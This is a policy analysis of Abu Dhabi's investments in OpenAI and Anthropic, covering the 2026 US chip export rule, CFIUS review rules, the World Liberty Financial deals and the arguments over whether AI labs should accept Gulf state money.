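The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presents the wider access to chips under the July 2026 rule as a reward for the UAE's help against Iran. The official texts support this explanation. Both cite the UAE's part in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign, and the rule covers military equipment and satellites as well as chips. The war probably explains why the United States went so far in July 2026, but it cannot explain the framework or the 2025 licences, which came before the war.

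### The arguments over exporting the chips

Supporters argue that the UAE will build AI data centres in any case, and that it is better for the United States if they run on American chips and cloud services. A country that depends on Nvidia's hardware must buy replacements every few years, which gives Washington continuing influence over how the country uses that hardware. If Washington blocked the sales, Huawei and other Chinese suppliers could gain both the business and the influence. The best evidence for this view is that G42 removed Chinese technology from its systems to keep its access to American technology.

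Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, makes a similar case, saying that the July rule will improve security and that some of the criticism was inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Core42 is one of the two Emirati companies that the rule frees from licensing, so its support is unsurprising.

The main objection is that China could still benefit. Chips could leave the UAE, which the rule describes as a global logistics hub that smuggling networks might exploit. The Bureau keeps an export control officer in the country, and large-scale smuggling would be hard to hide in a data centre that American companies help to run. Chinese customers could also rent the chips over the internet. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that critics fear this. Know-your-customer checks are the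 main defence, but they depend on the cloud provider noticing when a Chinese company rents through a subsidiary or a reseller in another country.

The July rule makes this defence more important. Freifeld writes that earlier licences for companies such as G42 were contentious partly because those companies might serve Chinese customers. Each application gave officials a chance to object. A former Commerce Department official told her that this debate inside the administration would now end. The rule keeps the licence requirements for forbidden uses and users. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, opposed the change because of Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in the Trump family's crypto business and the reported risk that chips could be diverted to China.

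Other critics worry that computing power will move abroad, because chips and money that go to Abu Dhabi could have gone to data centres in the United States, where American law applies and the government can protect them. The UAE's matching investment in the United States is meant to address this. Stargate UAE's 1 gigawatt is also small compared with the 10 gigawatts that OpenAI and its partners planned in the United States, though the full 5-gigawatt campus would be half that size. Even matching every dollar would not protect the chips in Abu Dhabi from Iranian missiles.

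## Whether the money gives Abu Dhabi influence over OpenAI

Nobody has publicly traced an OpenAI decision about safety, policy or model releases to MGX. MGX also cannot appoint OpenAI's directors, because only the OpenAI Foundation can. But an investor can also influence a company through rights in a private contract, the company's need for more money, other business between them, or the government that regulates it.

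### Formal rights and CFIUS

An investor without a board seat may still have an observer, who attends board meetings but cannot vote, or a right to see technical information. Neither OpenAI nor MGX has announced either arrangement, but their agreements are private. MGX does take board seats at other companies. When it bought 15% of TikTok's US business, its chief strategy and safety officer, David Scott, joined the seven-member board, according to UAE Preferred. MGX's stake in OpenAI is probably around 1% or less, which would rarely earn a board seat.

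Such rights also determine whether the US government can review the investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government agencies that the Treasury secretary chairs. It can recommend that the president block or undo a deal, and it can impose conditions such as a board made up of US citizens, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of a US business. It can review a smaller investment only if the business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and only if the investor gains at least one of the rights in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*:

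- access to important technical information that is not public
- a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director
- involvement, beyond voting its shares, in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data.

OpenAI very likely qualifies as such a business, if only because people tell ChatGPT about their health and finances. CFIUS's authority therefore depends on which rights MGX has. CFIUS can review even a small stake, and one official example is a 4% holding with the right to observe board meetings. But if MGX has none of these rights, its stake is passive and CFIUS has no authority over it. Financial information does not count as technical information, so MGX could see OpenAI's accounts and still be a passive investor.

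Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary, but in two situations the federal regulation *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* (eCFR) requires one at least 30 days before the deal closes.

The first rule covers foreign governments. Under the eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*, it applies when an investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive US business and a foreign government holds at least 49% of the votes in the investor. Abu Dhabi's government very likely meets the 49% threshold, but MGX's stake in OpenAI is far below 25%. If MGX invests through a fund, the 49% test applies to the company that manages the fund, so bringing in outside investors doesn't change the result.

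The second rule covers critical technology and has no minimum stake. It applies when an investor gains control or one of the rights above, and the US business makes technology that it would need US permission to export to that investor. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced models. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. OpenAI may have other technology that needs a licence, but if MGX's stake is passive, MGX had no duty to file under either rule.

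No public record shows that CFIUS reviewed MGX's stake. That is weak evidence that no review took place, because CFIUS works confidentially and publishes only totals. Its review of G42's investment in the American chipmaker Cerebras became public because Cerebras was preparing to list on the stock market and announced the clearance in March 2025. A prospectus from OpenAI could likewise disclose a review.

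Future reviews may be quicker. In February 2026 the Treasury asked for comments on a "Known Investor" programme that would fast-track foreign investors who meet strict conditions, according to Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a “Fast Track” CFIUS Known Investor* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the presidential memorandum behind the programme welcomes investment in advanced technology by allied sovereign wealth funds, provided they avoid partnerships with US adversaries. The UAE had reportedly long lobbied for a faster process.

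### The need for the next cheque

A company that expects to ask an investor for more money has a reason not to upset that investor, even if the investor never makes a demand. In a July 2025 memo to staff, which WIRED obtained, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that an investor's implied promise to join future rounds gives it some "soft power" and makes its requests harder to resist. He proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to anything else, and holding firm if investors asked for more.

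OpenAI has repeatedly raised money from MGX. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* counts the March 2026 round as MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI. This implies at least two earlier ones that neither company has publicised, unless the count treats instalments as separate investments. OpenAI's need for money was greatest in late 2026. It had postponed its stock-market listing, according to DoNews's *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story, and UAE funds were set to be the largest backers of its new round.

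Suppose OpenAI discovered that month that a UAE agency was using ChatGPT to track dissidents. It would have to decide whether to cut the agency off and whether to tell the public, while waiting for billions of dollars from the same government. OpenAI might choose a quieter response to protect the investment, even if no one in Abu Dhabi asked it to. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would have no way of knowing if money had played a part.

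MGX can gain only limited influence over OpenAI by threatening to withhold money. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised most of the money in the March 2026 round, so OpenAI has far more reason to worry about displeasing them. If MGX left OpenAI short of money, its own stake in OpenAI would also lose value. And once OpenAI lists on the stock market, it can sell shares to thousands of other investors.

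The clearest sign that Abu Dhabi wanted something besides shares is the reported option for OpenAI to lease computing capacity in the region. OpenAI does not have to use it, but a company that needs money and computing power may find it hard to turn down an investor that offers both.

### OpenAI's business in Abu Dhabi

On 2 November 2026, while the funding talks were still going on, Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, and OpenAI signed four agreements. Stanciuc (2026), in *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments*, describes three of them in detail:

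- **Government:** OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against Abu Dhabi's rules. A pilot is already running on food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decisions.
- **Investment:** Mubadala will use AI to find investments, analyse them and assess their risks. The third partner is Inception42, a subsidiary of G42.
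- **Sales across the UAE:** Inception42 and OpenAI will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools, and will build products for large organisations.

The fourth agreement covers energy.

MGX's two founding partners are tied to OpenAI's business, Mubadala as a customer and G42 through a subsidiary that helps sell OpenAI's models. Abu Dhabi could threaten to cancel contracts as well as to withhold investment. The force of a threat to cancel would depend on the contracts' value, which published accounts don't include. Even a $500 million contract would add about 1% to OpenAI's annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion.

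According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), regional funds were reportedly discussing the new round when OpenAI signed the contracts. The first part of the money arrived four days later. The timing suggests that the two sides treated the investment and the contracts as parts of one relationship, but no report shows that either was a condition of the other.

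OpenAI could also gain some bargaining power over Abu Dhabi if the emirate's officials come to rely on OpenAI's models to process permits, because replacing the models would be slow and expensive.

The location of the computers may matter more than the contracts. The government project runs in data centres inside the UAE, which OpenAI calls local inference. Running a model locally normally means keeping a copy of its weights on local machines, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without OpenAI's restrictions. The UAE's government has legal and physical power over these data centres that no shareholder has. Encryption and strict access controls reduce the risk of theft, but OpenAI would still have to protect its model in a country whose government is also its investor and customer.

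### Influence through Washington

Abu Dhabi could also try to influence OpenAI through the US government. Critics point to two deals with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Donald Trump and his sons founded in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, now Trump's envoy to the Middle East.

Associates of Sheikh Tahnoon signed a contract to buy the larger stake, 49% of World Liberty, for $500 million in January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later and reported that Sheikh Tahnoon had backed it. A World Liberty spokesperson then confirmed that the transaction had taken place (Weiss, 2026, *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*). The buyer was Aryam Investment 1, a company separate from MGX.

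Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* cites reports that the Trump family's companies received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board. According to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026), the Journal reported in August 2026 that Sheikh Tahnoon and his co-investors also held 49% of the holding company for World Liberty's planned bank. A US banking regulator had given the bank preliminary approval a few weeks earlier.

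The other deal did involve MGX, which in 2025 invested $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and paid in USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum, here one dollar. The issuer holds real dollars or safe investments to back the tokens and keeps the interest. So although the $2 billion went to Binance, World Liberty could earn interest on the reserves for as long as Binance held the tokens. The Senate staff quote a Bloomberg estimate that a 4% return would bring in $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million.

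The staff list ten policy decisions that benefited the UAE after the World Liberty sale. Besides the chip exports, they include a $1.4 billion arms sale, the clearance of G42's investment in Cerebras and the end of a federal lawsuit against Binance. In a February letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim asked the Treasury secretary whether CFIUS had reviewed the World Liberty purchase and whether he had discussed it with Trump. In a June letter on the same website (2026), five senior Senate Democrats called for hearings and raised MGX's use of USD1 and its stake in TikTok.

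World Liberty and the White House reject the accusation. World Liberty's spokesperson told Weiss that any link to the decisions on chips was "100% false", and objected to holding a private American company to a special standard for raising money. The White House said there is no conflict of interest because Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. That reply is weak because Trump knows what the trust owns and his family profits from it.

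The list of decisions does not show that the UAE bought any of them. Several have other plausible explanations. For example, the regulator that sued Binance also dropped cases against the American crypto companies Coinbase and Kraken. Phenomenal World (2026) argues that Trump's approach to the Gulf served both to enrich him and to strengthen American companies abroad. If so, a genuine policy reason for a decision would not rule out a private one.

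For any of this to affect OpenAI, US officials would have to use their power over the company on the UAE's behalf. They have such power. OpenAI limited public access to its GPT-5.6 model in mid-2026 after discussions with the administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. No evidence connects that decision to the UAE. Abu Dhabi would hardly need to pressure OpenAI over chips, because both want more of them in the UAE's data centres.

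### Have investors changed any OpenAI decision?

The best-documented case of investor pressure on OpenAI concerns its corporate structure. Investors committed large sums in the 2024 and 2025 rounds on the condition that OpenAI restructure to remove the cap on their returns, and OpenAI did so. MGX was one of those investors in 2024 and very likely in 2025. But SoftBank had far more money at stake, and OpenAI itself wanted the change so that it could raise more money. No account singles out MGX as having insisted on it.

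The available evidence shows that Abu Dhabi has several ways to influence OpenAI and gets some business benefits from the relationship, but not that it has changed how OpenAI tests its models or decides when to release them. Access to OpenAI's internal discussions might change this conclusion.

### The arguments over taking the money

Anthropic is a useful comparison because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out both sides of the argument in writing. The company had earlier declined Saudi money, according to The American Bazaar. In a memo that *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) dates to 20 July 2025, Amodei told staff that the company would now seek investment from the UAE and Qatar.

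Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, sought Gulf investment mainly because the Middle East had, by his estimate, $100 billion or more to invest. He wrote that without this money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" that gave the investors no further role. The strongest argument for OpenAI's position is similar, since few others can invest that much and a small stake carries little formal power.

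Supporters in Washington add that the UAE is an American partner, and that its money is better spent on American companies than on Chinese ones. Altman has also praised the UAE itself, saying in November 2026 that it was setting "a bold, global standard" for the use of AI. He had just signed four agreements there, so his praise was partly commercial.

Amodei also raised a moral objection to the money. He accepted that it would "enrich dictators", but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The UAE's rulers are not elected, and the country bans political parties. Members of Congress objected to the 2025 arms sale because of evidence that the UAE was arming the Rapid Support Forces, a militia in Sudan's civil war. The UAE denies arming the group. The Senate staff also note that Xiao once ran a messaging app that US intelligence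 agencies had identified as an Emirati spying tool, according to The New York Times.

Even a purely financial stake is open to the objection that it enriches Abu Dhabi's rulers, because its purpose is profit. After co-leading Anthropic's February 2026 round, MGX joined a later $65 billion round and bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November. Varghese reports that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg the firm's unrealised gain was about $20 billion at the closing price on 19 November. Abu Dhabi can spend such gains on anything, including surveillance or weapons, even if it has no influence over Anthropic.

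The security objection is that an authoritarian state could gain a say over a technology with military uses. Amodei had earlier argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. A passive stake is a reasonable answer to concerns about votes and technical secrets, but it doesn't address the soft power he described, which grows with each funding round in which a lab needs the same investor.

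Another objection, which applies to any large investor, is that more money lets labs buy more chips and build more powerful systems before researchers know how to make them safe. Campaign groups such as PauseAI, which want governments to halt the training of more powerful models, have reason to oppose the funding whoever supplies it. The usual reply is that if one lab refuses the money, its rivals will take it and move ahead. MGX already backs OpenAI's rivals, which supports this reply.

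How much turning down the UAE's money would slow OpenAI depends on whether other investors would replace it. In March 2026, MGX supplied less than a tenth of a very large funding round, and OpenAI could probably have raised that money elsewhere. By November, other investors were pulling back, and turning down the UAE's money would probably have forced OpenAI to cut its spending or sell shares at a lower price.
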